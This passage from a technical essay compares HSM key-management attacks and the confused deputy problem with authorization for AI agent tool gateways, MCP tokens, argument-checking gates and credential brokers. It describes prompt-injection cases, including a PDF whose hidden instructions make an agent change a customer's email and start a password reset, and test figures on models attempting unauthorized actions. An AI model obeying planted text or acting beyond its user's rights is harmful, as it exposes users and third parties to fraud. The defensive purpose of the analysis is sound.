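Letting the caller choose the secret's position created a worse problem. The cipher works on blocks of fixed size, so a caller could move the secret relative to the block boundaries to isolate a small piece of it and test guesses for that piece alone. Since a byte has 256 possible values, guessing an eight-byte key one byte at a time takes at most 8 × 256, or 2,048, guesses, compared with up to 256^8, or about 18 billion billion, for the whole key at once. Any key that the module was allowed to export was at risk, including keys that banks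 had stored long before the new commands existed.

Adida and colleagues worked from IBM's documentation. The byte-by-byte result assumes that the position need not fall on a block boundary. They thought this likely because the documentation requires the message length to be a multiple of eight bytes but places no such condition on the position. The forgery result does not depend on that assumption. A narrower command could have let the caller choose among formats stored in the module instead of writing text, but IBM would then have had to add a format for each new type of card.

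### Each command checked alone

In all these cases, the device examined each call on its own, checking that the keys had the right types and that those types permitted the command. But the policy limited what a caller could learn over any number of calls, which can't be determined from a single call.

The difference can be stated exactly. Let K be everything the caller has at the start, such as encrypted keys and account numbers. Let C(K) be everything it can obtain by giving the device items it already has, doing its own calculations on the results, and repeating this as often as it likes. For a secret s, the policy is

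s ∉ C(K)

Checking commands one at a time shows only that no command returns s directly from the inputs its designer had in mind. It doesn't rule out a sequence of commands that reveals s, because the output of one command can be an input that the designer of another never considered. Bond and Anderson's program approximated C(K) for the Visa module, and Tookan searches the C(K) of a modelled token. A full account of C(K) also includes what the caller learns from refusals and error messages, which some published attacks on PIN checking and message padding relied on.

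Adding a command can enlarge C(K) but never shrink it. A reviewer who examines only the new command can miss what it allows in combination with existing ones, as happened with the 4758. Checking every pair of different commands in a set of 150 means checking 11,175 pairs, and this would still miss flaws that need three commands or the same command twice. Removing a command can shrink C(K), which explains why cutting functions worked for the restricted tokens.

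Labelling secrets by sensitivity is only a partial defence. If the PIN derivation key is highly secret, then any key that can encrypt it must be equally secret, and so must any key that can encrypt that one. Bond and Anderson compare this to military classification systems, and note that such schemes tend to classify so little that the system is insecure or so much that nobody can use it. Secrecy labels also don't stop a caller from putting a known key in a trusted position, which can break the system without the caller reading anything secret.

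Per-call authorization for AI agents has the same weakness as these checks, because it does not calculate what a series of approved calls adds up to. That calculation is harder for an agent's tools than for an HSM. Bond and Anderson could write a short description of what each command did to each type of key, but a tool that sends an email or runs a program has no such description.

### Three repairs and their limits

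One repair is to separate key roles so that no key has two that conflict, such as wrapping and decrypting. Clulow's double import shows that this rule works only if it covers every copy of a key for the key's whole life. Several researchers have proved configurations secure on the assumption that attributes never change. Focardi and Luccio consider that assumption unrealistic for general use, because PKCS#11 allows changes and many applications may depend on them.

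A later version of PKCS#11 added the attribute wrap_with_trusted. The device exports a key with this attribute only after encrypting it with a wrapping key that the Security Officer, a separate administrative account, has marked as trusted. Nobody can remove the attribute once it is set. An application can still request an export, but it no longer decides which key protects the exported one.

The standard does not require the attribute on sensitive keys, and Focardi and Luccio found no guidance on how to create or manage trusted keys. If a trusted key may also decrypt, the two-line flaw returns. If one trusted key can wrap another, a caller may be able to import the wrapped key again with different permissions. Focardi and Luccio's configuration therefore forbids exporting trusted keys, which rules out a hierarchy in which some wrapping keys protect others.

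Their configuration, which they checked by machine, adds a key manager account that creates the wrapping keys and never runs ordinary applications. An attacker who takes over an application then cannot extract a sensitive key, even by calling every command available to that application. The guarantee fails if the attacker also takes over the key manager or the Security Officer. The arrangement is particularly useful to cloud providers, which have to offer the standard interface so that customers' existing applications work. An organisation with its own HSM can instead switch off wrapping or use a special set of commands.

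When **attributes are bound to the wrapped key**, the device protects a key's permissions together with the key, so anyone who imports it gets the same permissions it had before export. This deals with the cause of the double import. Clulow called the missing information a fundamental design flaw that needed a new format for wrapped keys, and warned that this might break compatibility with existing systems. In 2016, OASIS received a proposal, *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2*, to wrap a key's attributes along with the key. *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) observed that researchers had repeatedly asked for such a mechanism, and offered a formally verified design.

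Some products get part of this benefit in other ways. Entrust documents HSMs in which a wrapping key can have two templates, one specifying which keys it may wrap and the other specifying the attributes of any key it imports. The device refuses an import if the caller asks for conflicting attributes. The wrapped key still does not include its permissions, so every device that imports it needs a suitable template. Stanley-Oakes, in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*, also avoids a new format by placing more restrictions on the commands.

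### What PKCS#11 version 3.2 offers

Version 3.1 became a standard in July 2023. The committee approved version 3.2 as a specification in November 2025, and OASIS held a final public review that ended on 17 May 2026 (OASIS, 2026). The next day, OASIS was preparing a press release for version 3.2's expected approval as a full standard.

OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025) adds functions for authenticated wrapping and unwrapping with two widely used modes of the AES cipher. Authenticated encryption lets a device detect whether someone has altered a wrapped key or forged one without knowing the wrapping key. It preserves a key's permissions only if they are part of the data that the device authenticates. The OASIS committee discussion in which the functions got their names was about a different problem, how to let the device choose the one-time values that these modes require.

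The specification still includes the older wrapping functions and the commands that derive a key by extracting part of an existing key or by XORing it with chosen data. Clulow had questioned 22 years earlier whether these derivation commands belonged in the standard. In 2021 a member of the OASIS committee acknowledged that it was unclear when a program could change wrap_with_trusted and several other attributes, and postponed the necessary rework to version 3.2.

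The accompanying advice has changed little. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) repeats the assurance that "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Nobody can switch off the sensitive attribute, but the two-line flaw still reveals the key's value. The guide does not warn about conflicting roles, so an organisation that buys a device with the current interface still has to find and apply a safe configuration itself.

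A safe configuration still does not limit how callers use the keys because, according to the guide, a logged-in user may perform any operation the device supports. Focardi and Luccio give the example of a certification authority, an organisation whose signatures vouch for the identity of websites. An intruder who can send commands to its HSM can have false certificates signed. Once the authority discovers those certificates and shuts the intruder out, it can revoke them. If the intruder had copied the signing key, the authority would have to revoke the key, which would invalidate every certificate ever signed with it.

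## The confused deputy: when a service uses its own rights for the caller

Exploiting most of the flaws in the security modules took a sequence of commands, but a single accepted request can be enough if a service has rights its caller lacks and uses them on whatever the caller names. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

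### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

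SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

The compiler ran with the rights of the user who started it, which it needed for the debugging output, and it also had the licence, which it needed for the statistics. Because a request to open a file contained only the file's name, the compiler could not specify which rights it meant to use, so the operating system allowed the request if either the user's rights or the licence was sufficient.

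The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. As Hardy points out, it became wrong when the staff gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated purpose, and they could have foreseen this only by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, if an operator gives a tool gateway's account more rights so that one new tool will work, every older tool that takes a name from the agent gets those rights too.

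Checking the file name would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some people had legitimate access to SYSX. Blocking only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and staff would have had to change the compiler whenever they added another. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of rights. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two sources, and some rights had nothing to do with files.

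The rules for opening a file also kept growing. Each clause that allowed more access created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen ands and ors. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which combines a file's name with the right to use it.

### Three premises

The argument that such a service is unsafe has three premises:

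1. Naming is separate from authorizing, so a caller can give the service the name of an object that the caller has no right to use.
2. The service has rights to some objects that the caller lacks.
3. Those rights apply automatically to every request the service makes, which security researchers call ambient authority.

If all three hold and the service acts on the names it receives, the caller can affect every object in the set

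N ∩ (S \ U)

where N is the set of objects the caller can name, S is the set the service may change, and U is the set the caller may change. BILL was in this set. The set is empty if callers can name only what they have a right to use, or if the service has no rights beyond the caller's. If the third premise fails, the set may still contain objects, but the service can choose to open the caller's file with the caller's rights alone, and the request for BILL is refused.

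A tool gateway exists to hold rights that the agent lacks, so its designer can reduce those rights but not remove them all. The designer also has to control which objects the agent can name or which rights apply to each request.

In a 2009 mailing-list message, Miller gives two conditions for avoiding the problem. A request should use only rights that the requester has, and only those the requester chooses to include. Ordinary access control enforces only the first condition. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, and the harm occurred because it applied that permission to a request that should have relied on the user's rights.

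In the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), security researcher Alan Karp defined the term in one sentence, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp reports that many people working on AI agent safety mistake the problem for a failure to clean up inputs or to apply least privilege. Cleaning up inputs would not have stopped the misuse of BILL, which was a well-formed file name. Under least privilege, a licence for STAT alone would have protected BILL, but a user could still have named STAT and overwritten the statistics.

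Web browsers have the same weakness. Tyler Close's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares them to Hardy's compiler, because a browser acts both for its user and for the pages it displays. When it sends a request to a site, it automatically attaches the user's cookies, the small files that show the user has logged in. A hostile page can therefore make the browser send a request that the site treats as the user's own. The usual defence is for the site to put an unguessable value in its own forms and reject any request without it, since the browser does not attach that value automatically.

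### Whether checking the caller's identity is enough

Most systems decide access with an access control list (ACL), which records who may do what to each object. Close's *ACLs don't* argues that the ACL model cannot produce correct access decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass between parties.

Close (2009) gave an example during a debate over new rules for requests between websites. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage service. The photo site asks the printing site to start a job, and the printing site replies with the address of an empty file. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy a photo to that address. If the printing site instead replies with the address of one of the user's existing photos, the storage service overwrites that photo. The storage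 service correctly identifies the photo site as the requester, and the photo site has the right to change the file, but the storage service has no information showing that the printing site chose the address.

Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, replied that the photo site had trusted potentially hostile input. Close asked what check the photo site should have made, and argued that Hickson's position would mean never accepting an identifier from a site that might be hostile. Hickson has a point in this case, since the photo site could refuse any address that belongs to its own files. But it would need to know how the storage service names files and update the check when that changes. Hardy had rejected checks on names in SYSX for much the same reason.

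Earlier that month, van Kesteren (2009) had suggested giving untrusted code on a web page its own identity, so that it could communicate with the rest of the page only through messages. This helps when several parties share one identity, as advertisements and the page around them may, but not in the photo example, where all three parties already have separate identities.

Another approach is to check every program involved in a request. Java and Microsoft's .NET adopted a version called stack inspection. When code attempts a sensitive action, the system checks that every caller in the chain of calls still in progress has permission. *Beyond stack inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes a known flaw in this method, which misses code that has already finished but can still influence the action. An agent's tool calls can create the same problem. By the time an agent requests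 a payment, the tool that fetched a hostile document has already returned its result, so a check of the calls in progress would miss it.

Identity checks do work in simpler cases if the service uses the caller's identity to decide whether the caller may use the named object. The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant with a tool that retrieved records by patient number. The tool used the application's rights to the whole database, so a logged-in patient could get another patient's record by asking for it. Instructing the model to retrieve only the current patient's record stopped the direct request, but text hidden in a document got around the instruction. The researchers then changed the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in user's. They also gave a shorter version that takes no patient number and always gets the patient's identity from the login session.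 The shorter version removes the first premise, because the model can no longer name another patient.

The comparison is harder if the service doesn't know what its callers may access. Karp notes that telling the service about a caller's permissions can violate policy or even the law, such as US medical privacy rules. In such cases, the caller has to send evidence of its right to the object along with the request.

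Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), formally define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item, the attacker either cannot influence its final value or could have written that value directly. They prove that ordinary access control does not guarantee this, and that capabilities prevent only some of the attacks.

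Rajani and colleagues' definition is broader than Karp's because it includes cases where the deputy chooses the object and the attacker influences only what the deputy writes there. This suits agents better, since a gateway might always update the correct customer's record and still let the agent enter a false email address. But the broader definition needs an exception for influence that the designer intends. For example, a longer program may properly lead to a larger bill, so users of a compiler can influence the billing file without attacking it. Rajani and colleagues let the designer mark such operations as endorsed and exclude them from the test.

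### The agent as deputy and the gateway as deputy

An agent system can contain two confused deputies. The agent may act for an outsider who has planted text in something it reads, and the gateway may act for the agent.

| | Agent as an outsider's deputy | Gateway as the agent's deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the right | The author of a web page, email or document | The agent |
| Whose rights do the harm | Those the user gave the agent | Those of the gateway's own account |
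| What goes wrong | The model treats outside text as the user's instruction | The gateway applies its rights to the agent's choice of object or value |
| What has to happen first | The agent reads hostile text | The agent sends the request, for any reason |
| Main repair | Limit what outside text can lead the agent to do | Check each request against rights the agent is meant to have |

The confusion arises differently in the agent than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the user's file name and the name of the statistics file by separate routes, so its programmers always knew which was which and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. A language model receives the user's request and the outside text in the same context, and may confuse them. Giving the compiler a way to choose which rights to use solved the problem, but an agent that has mistaken a stranger's instruction for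 the user's will choose the wrong rights.

The gateway can become the agent's confused deputy even when no outsider is involved, because an agent's own mistakes or aims can lead it to make the same requests that planted text would. Protection against prompt injection therefore doesn't fix the gateway.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Nik Kale, an engineer who works on standards for agent identity, gives an example in which the agent is the confused deputy. A user asks the agent to summarize a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, replacing the email address on a customer's account with the attacker's and then starting a password reset. Every credential is valid and narrowly scoped, and the record of who delegated what to whom is complete.

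Whether the gateway is also a confused deputy here depends on the user's rights. If the user is allowed to change customers' addresses, the gateway used no right that the user lacked, so only the agent is a confused deputy, and a check of the user's rights would not have prevented the change. If the user is not allowed to and the gateway used its own rights, both are confused deputies, and the check would have prevented the change. In Quarkslab's demonstration, too, the repaired tool rejected the request even though the model still followed the planted text. Repairing the gateway can thus limit a confused agent to what its user is allowed to do, but the user's rights may be broad.

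Kale also cites a real case from April 2026, an indirect prompt injection in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Microsoft gave it an official vulnerability number, which the firm that coordinated the disclosure called highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform. The agent fits the definition of a confused deputy because an outsider used its access to data. The patch closed one route by which data could leave but did not remove the underlying confusion, so an attacker who plants text could still misuse whatever other access such an agent has.

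To address this, Kale proposes that the software around the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. A tool would then refuse any operation that differs from the record. For example, a request to summarize a PDF would not permit a change of email address. But the tool would compare only the operation, so the record would still match if the user asked for a change of address and planted text supplied the wrong one. Kale therefore also recommends splitting important changes into a draft and a separate confirmation, optionally with human approval. A person who sees the new address at the confirmation step might notice the error.

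### One administrator token for every caller

A gateway easily becomes the agent's deputy if it uses one powerful credential for everyone. Suppose a company puts an MCP gateway in front of its project tracker, and an engineer gives the gateway an administrator's token so every tool works for every employee. Even if the gateway identifies each caller correctly, it sends every request to the tracker as the administrator.

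The tracker's rules about who may open which project no longer have any effect, because its administrator may open them all. The tracker's log records the gateway as the source of every action. The gateway now has to reproduce the tracker's access rules, including the effect of every argument, and keep them up to date as people change teams. If the gateway allows something the tracker's rules would forbid, some agent has access it was never meant to have.

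Developers choose this arrangement because one token takes a few minutes to install and some services do not offer a separate token for each user. For servers that run as a local process on the user's machine, the Model Context Protocol recommends taking credentials from the environment instead of following its authorization procedure. Every request to such a server then uses whatever rights those credentials carry, which is ambient authority in Hardy's sense.

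One client can also use consent that a user gave to another. An MCP server may act as a proxy for an outside service and use the same client identifier there for all its own clients. Once a user approves access, the outside service may store the approval and skip the question next time, even if a different client is now behind the proxy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious client could exploit this to get access that the user never approved. Proxies must therefore record which clients each user has approved and ask the user about each new client before contacting the outside service. The July 2026 version deprecated the form of client registration that the attack relies on, but the rule still matters for servers that support that form.

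Many organisations are moving towards central gateways. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the NSA both recommend putting identity, scope and logging in a layer in front of all servers. A central layer can apply rules consistently, while separate development teams are unlikely to do so. But if the layer also holds an administrator token for each service, one overly broad rule can expose all of them.

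### What audience-bound tokens and token exchange repair

An audience-bound token names the server that may accept it, so an MCP server can reject tokens meant for other services. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token. A server that calls another service must get a separate token from that service's authorization server instead of forwarding the client's token.

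These rules prevent a server from passing tokens through, a practice that had caused several problems. A client whose token also works at the service behind the gateway can contact that service directly and bypass the gateway's limits and logging. The service may also accept a forwarded token on the assumption that the gateway has checked it. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

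However, an audience restricts where a token works, not what its holder may do there. An administrator's token for the project tracker can have the right audience, so the gateway can reject every client token meant for another service, obtain a separate token for the tracker as the rules require, and still give every agent an administrator's rights.

Token exchange can narrow those rights, shrinking the set S above towards the user's own rights. The gateway presents the user's incoming token to an authorization server, which returns a new token for the service behind the gateway. The new token can identify the user and carry narrower scopes, so the service can apply its own access rules again. This works only if the service recognises individual users and the authorization server issues tokens with suitable limits.

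The developers of an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, faced this choice. Their server had been passing its clients' tokens straight to Nextcloud. The design record *ADR-005* sets out two replacements. By default, the server accepts tokens that list both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences, but operators can choose token exchange instead. The default is simpler, but a client with such a token and a network route to Nextcloud could bypass the MCP server. Token exchange prevents this if the server does not share the new token.

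Even when a gateway uses token exchange correctly, the new token may let the agent do everything the user can do, and the designer often wants to allow less. A finance manager may have the right to pay any supplier but want an assistant to pay only three of them. The bank receives a request with the manager's rights and has no reason to refuse it, so the rule about the three suppliers has to be in the gateway or in the token. Token exchange also doesn't stop planted text from directing the agent to do things the user is allowed to do.

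Adoption is also uneven. Dhamsania recounts that MCP launched in November 2024 without an authorization framework and did not require clients to name the intended server until June 2025, so older servers may rely on assumptions that the protocol has since dropped. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for future releases.

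### Frameworks that check the tool but not the arguments

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that passes the model's proposed calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether each framework, by default, checks a call's actual argument values against a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check fails.

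LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex all limit which tools an agent can use, but none of them checks the argument values in this way by default. The "capability gates" of the title are these tool lists, not capabilities in the security sense. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, generally check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. A human approves the call only if a developer adds that step. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes on the model's arguments. If it doesn't exist, the model receives an error message and the framework raises no security alert.

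Stripe's toolkit has two further limits: a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key that narrows what the toolkit can do in the merchant's account. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other payment details that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which may make other checks.

Checking an argument's form cannot close this gap, because an attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's. A framework that accepts any well-formed number lets the model's output determine who is paid. The tool, acting as the agent's deputy, then makes the payment with the application's credentials. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a documented design choice that leaves authorization to developers, and does not claim that any of the three products has a vulnerability. The practical risk is that a developer may mistake the tool list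 for a complete access policy.

How often the gap matters depends partly on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, planted text presented as part of the user's task led the 12 cheaper models to attempt an unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within both groups, and one flagship model made no attempts. All the tests used harmless substitutes for real services, so the figures measure attempts, not successful thefts. Newer models may well do better, but the frameworks' default is the same whichever model a developer connects.

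### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow each call. It first checks that the policy lists the tool, then compares restricted arguments, such as a payout account, with a list of approved values. For payments and refunds, it requires the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling. For tools that change something, the policy can also require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate refuses any call that does not pass every check, including calls that cause an error in ScopeGate itself.

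The approved values have to come from a person or system that the model cannot influence. If a model could add accounts to the list, planted text could lead it to approve the attacker's account and then pay that account. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to policies drafted in advance, so operators must not take any part of a policy from a model's output.

In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default path changed the payout account to one the attacker had chosen. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the account was not on its list. Mellafe Zuvic then tested 48 fixed variations, including altered spellings, wrong data types, unusual amounts and missing idempotency keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a separate test, an attacking model received the reasons for each refusal.

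The fixed tests had already exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which refused amounts above a ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") got through because checking whether it is greater than any number always returns false. The corrected rule accepts only finite numbers within the permitted range. Rules that list what to accept are generally safer against unforeseen values than rules that list what to refuse, because they reject anything not listed.

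Mellafe Zuvic states that the 0 of 48 result applies only to the variations tested and does not prove that no bypass exists. The result also can't be converted into a probability of failure, because one person chose the variations instead of drawing them at random from all possible attacks. Timing attacks, flaws that depend on earlier calls, and attempts to corrupt the policy through several agents remain untested. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but this is a small sample. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all 10 about once in 18 trials.

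ScopeGate's approach works best if the designer can list the legitimate values in advance, which is realistic for a merchant's own payout accounts. A support agent that refunds thousands of customers needs a rule that connects each refund to its customer and purchase, since a list of all customers would let the agent refund the wrong one. For the text of an email, there is no useful list of approved values.

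The published rules also apply to each payment separately, so a 100-dollar limit doesn't stop an agent from making fifty approved refunds of 90 dollars each. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this either, because it blocks only repeats of the same request.

The gateway has to check the same values that the tool will use. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that Akamai, a network security company, warned before the July 2026 release of MCP that differences between a message's headers and its body could let calls past security controls. If a gateway approves a call because the account number in the header is on its approved list, but the tool pays the account in the body, the list offers no protection.

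## Credential brokers: using a secret without holding it

After a gateway approves a call's values, the call still needs a credential, and many agents can read their own credentials. Kim and colleagues found that many frameworks guide developers to keep service keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that programs in the agent's environment can read. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine production agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file contained 12 keys, and another agent's credentials were all in a file that every program on its machine could read. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

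A credential broker takes these copies away from the agent but lets it keep using the services.

### From a connector's name to an authenticated request

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault. The vault keeps a record for each outside service, called a connector, that contains the service's address, the secret, and the header that carries the secret. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier. When that code sends a request to the address on record, the vault adds the secret before the request leaves. The service receives an ordinary authenticated request, and its answer goes back to the agent. The vault does not add the secret to requests sent to any other address.

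Maiti puts the broker in a sidecar, a separate container that runs next to the agent's own. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar checks the destination, size and rate before adding the key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine. The agent writes a named placeholder where the secret should go, and the gateway fills it in only after authorizing the call. Docker's sandboxes separate supplying a secret from approving its use for particular domains, so storing a key doesn't by itself let an agent use it.

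A broker can't insert a credential into encrypted traffic that it can't read. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two solutions. The broker can decrypt each request, add the credential and re-encrypt it, but then the agent's software has to trust the broker's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a custom tool, and a service outside the agent's environment makes the authenticated request. This avoids decryption, but a developer has to provide a tool for each service.

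### What the agent can no longer do, and what it still can

A broker prevents the agent and other programs in its environment from copying the secret. In 2025, according to *Agent Authenticator*, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools installed there to help search. They would have found no credentials on a machine whose credentials were all in a broker elsewhere.

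Nobody can replay the secret from another machine without a copy of it. Someone who steals a connector's identifier gets only a name, which is useless without access to the broker.

A broker also prevents many leaks through logs. Once a key is in a model's context, the surrounding software may copy it into conversation histories, memory stores, generated code and error reports. Kenney and colleagues note that if the key never enters the context, most of those places never receive it. The exceptions are the broker's own logs and the responses it passes back. CapSeal, the broker from Jin and colleagues, therefore removes credentials from responses. A designer also has to watch for requests that create credentials. If the agent is allowed to request a new access token from a service and the broker returns the response unchanged, the agent then holds a credential that may work as well as the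 original secret.

Some designs let the agent hold a credential but make copies less useful. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue agents a short-lived credential for each operation, so that a copy left in a log soon expires. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) binds each token to the identity of one program, so no other program can use a stolen token. As Surapani and colleagues observe, proof that the right program holds a token does not show that the model chose the tool for an authorized purpose.

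The same gap exists when the agent holds nothing. Let R be the set of operations that a service will perform for a given credential, and let A be the set of requests that the broker accepts. The agent can then bring about everything in

R ∩ A

Hiding the credential changes neither R nor A. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has no secrets but still overwhelms a project's maintainers with pointless issues and proposed changes. To prevent such harm, the designer has to shrink R by issuing a narrower credential, or shrink A with stricter rules in the broker.

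### The SSH agent

Programmers have used a broker of this kind, ssh-agent, for decades. It is not an AI agent. To log in to a remote computer over SSH, a user's software signs data about the connection with a private key. ssh-agent keeps the unlocked key in memory and signs on request, so the user doesn't have to type a passphrase each time. Programs that can reach it can list the public keys and request signatures, but they cannot get the private keys.

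Users can also forward access to ssh-agent, which lets programs on a remote computer send signing requests back to the user's own machine. This is convenient for logging in from that computer to a third. However, Damien Miller (2022) explains in *SSH agent restriction* that an attacker who controls the remote computer has full use of the keys and can log in wherever they work, even though the keys never leave the user's machine. (Damien Miller develops OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, and is not the Mark Miller who wrote *Robust Composition*.)

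Before 2022, users could set keys to expire or require confirmation of each signature. The confirmation window could not show which computer the login was for or what route the request had taken. An attacker who knew when a user was likely to log in could therefore send a request then and hope the user approved it.

OpenSSH 8.9 let users restrict "where and how" their keys can be used, whereas previously a forwarded key worked at any host that accepted it (Edge, 2022). For example, a user might allow a key to log in to computer A, and through A to computer B under one username. The ssh-agent program then refuses to sign for any other destination and doesn't list the key on computers outside the permitted paths.

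To enforce such a limit, ssh-agent has to know what it is signing. The developers made two changes to give it that information:

1. When SSH software opens a connection to ssh-agent, it first sends a message that links the current SSH session to the remote server's host key, the public key that identifies the server. The server's own signature proves the link.
2. The login request that ssh-agent signs now includes the host key of the server for which the login is meant.

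Before signing, ssh-agent checks the server's host key and the login username against the user's list of permitted destinations. The signature covers the host key, so an attacker cannot obtain a signature for a permitted server and use it at another.

The path to the destination is less certain. The software on each computer along the way reports the next hop, and an attacker who controls one of those computers can run software that doesn't. The attacker can then let other machines use the keys, but only for destinations the user permitted through the compromised computer. Miller advises users to think of each permission as delegating a key to a host and consider it "only slightly more trustworthy than the delegate is".

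The check works only because login requests have a fixed format that includes the destination. People also use SSH keys to sign changes to code, but that data doesn't include a destination, so ssh-agent refuses to sign it with a restricted key. A related rule covers keys on hardware tokens that also work for logging in to websites. According to the manual Arch Linux publishes, if such a key was not made for SSH, ssh-agent by default signs only what looks like an SSH login or a signature from OpenSSH's own signing tool. Without this rule, the key's owner could unknowingly let others use it for website logins.

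The developers also considered having each remote server sign the requests it forwarded. This would have given better evidence of the path those requests took, but Miller writes that it risked creating a new, exposed "signing oracle" for the server's own host key.

Destination limits have practical weaknesses too. According to the manual from OpenBSD, the project that develops OpenSSH, keys have no such limits by default, and using restricted keys over a forwarded connection requires support in the remote client and server. In August 2026, OpenSSH (2026) fixed a flaw that made ssh-agent refuse the messages identifying forwarded connections while it was locked. Remote programs could later perform operations meant only for local ones, including using restricted keys. In 2025, OpenSSH moved the connection point for ssh-agent out of a shared temporary directory so that restricted programs with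 access to that directory would not "ambiently have the ability to use keys".

Even when the limits work perfectly, they control only which computer the caller logs in to and under which user name, not which commands the caller then runs.

### How much the caller still chooses

Brokers can be compared by how many decisions they leave to the agent.

| Design | What the agent chooses | What the broker can check | Examples |
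|---|---|---|---|
| General signing service | The message, and where to use the signature | Very little, unless the message has a format it can interpret | ssh-agent without destination limits |
| Proxy tied to a host | The operation and its contents | The address, and often the size and rate of requests | Maiti's sidecar, Corvic's vault |
| Broker for typed actions | Values for the fields of an approved action | The type of action, each field, and the number of actions | CapSeal, GitHub's workflows |

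Tying a proxy to one host may do nothing to prevent harmful use, although it sounds much stricter than a signing service. A GitHub token already works only at GitHub, so if the proxy accepts every request to GitHub, the agent can do everything the token allows. The restriction does keep the token from reaching other servers, which protects against theft. Host limits reduce what the agent can do only if the same credential works at several hosts and the proxy permits fewer of them.

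Some proxies also examine the contents of requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for git, the program most developers use to record and share code changes. Inside the sandbox, git uses a limited credential to authenticate to the proxy. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the operation, for example to confirm that the agent is sending changes only to the configured branch, a separate line of work within the repository. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request. The agent can use ordinary git commands and still chooses everything it writes to that branch.

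A broker for typed actions goes further by listing what the agent may do. One example is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on code repositories and entered public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The agent has read-only access and no secrets. To change something, it submits a proposal, which the system stores until the agent has finished. Fixed checks then discard any type of change that the workflow's author did not permit, enforce a maximum number, such as three proposed code changes per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links. According to the project's website, a separate job with its own permissions makes the remaining changes. One drawback is that an agent can't build on the result of its own change within the same run.

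### CapSeal's reasons for typed actions

Jin and colleagues reject a general proxy for web requests because it would leave the agent free to redirect requests, alter their contents or smuggle credentials through loosely checked fields. Instead, the agent first asks CapSeal for a capability that covers a particular method, host and path, and names a schema for the request's contents. A policy engine grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval. Since the agent proposes the scope, how narrow the limits are depends on the policy.

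When the agent uses the capability, CapSeal checks the request's method, host and path, then its size and headers, and rejects any authorization header the agent supplied. It also checks the contents against the schema. It uses the secret only if every check passes.

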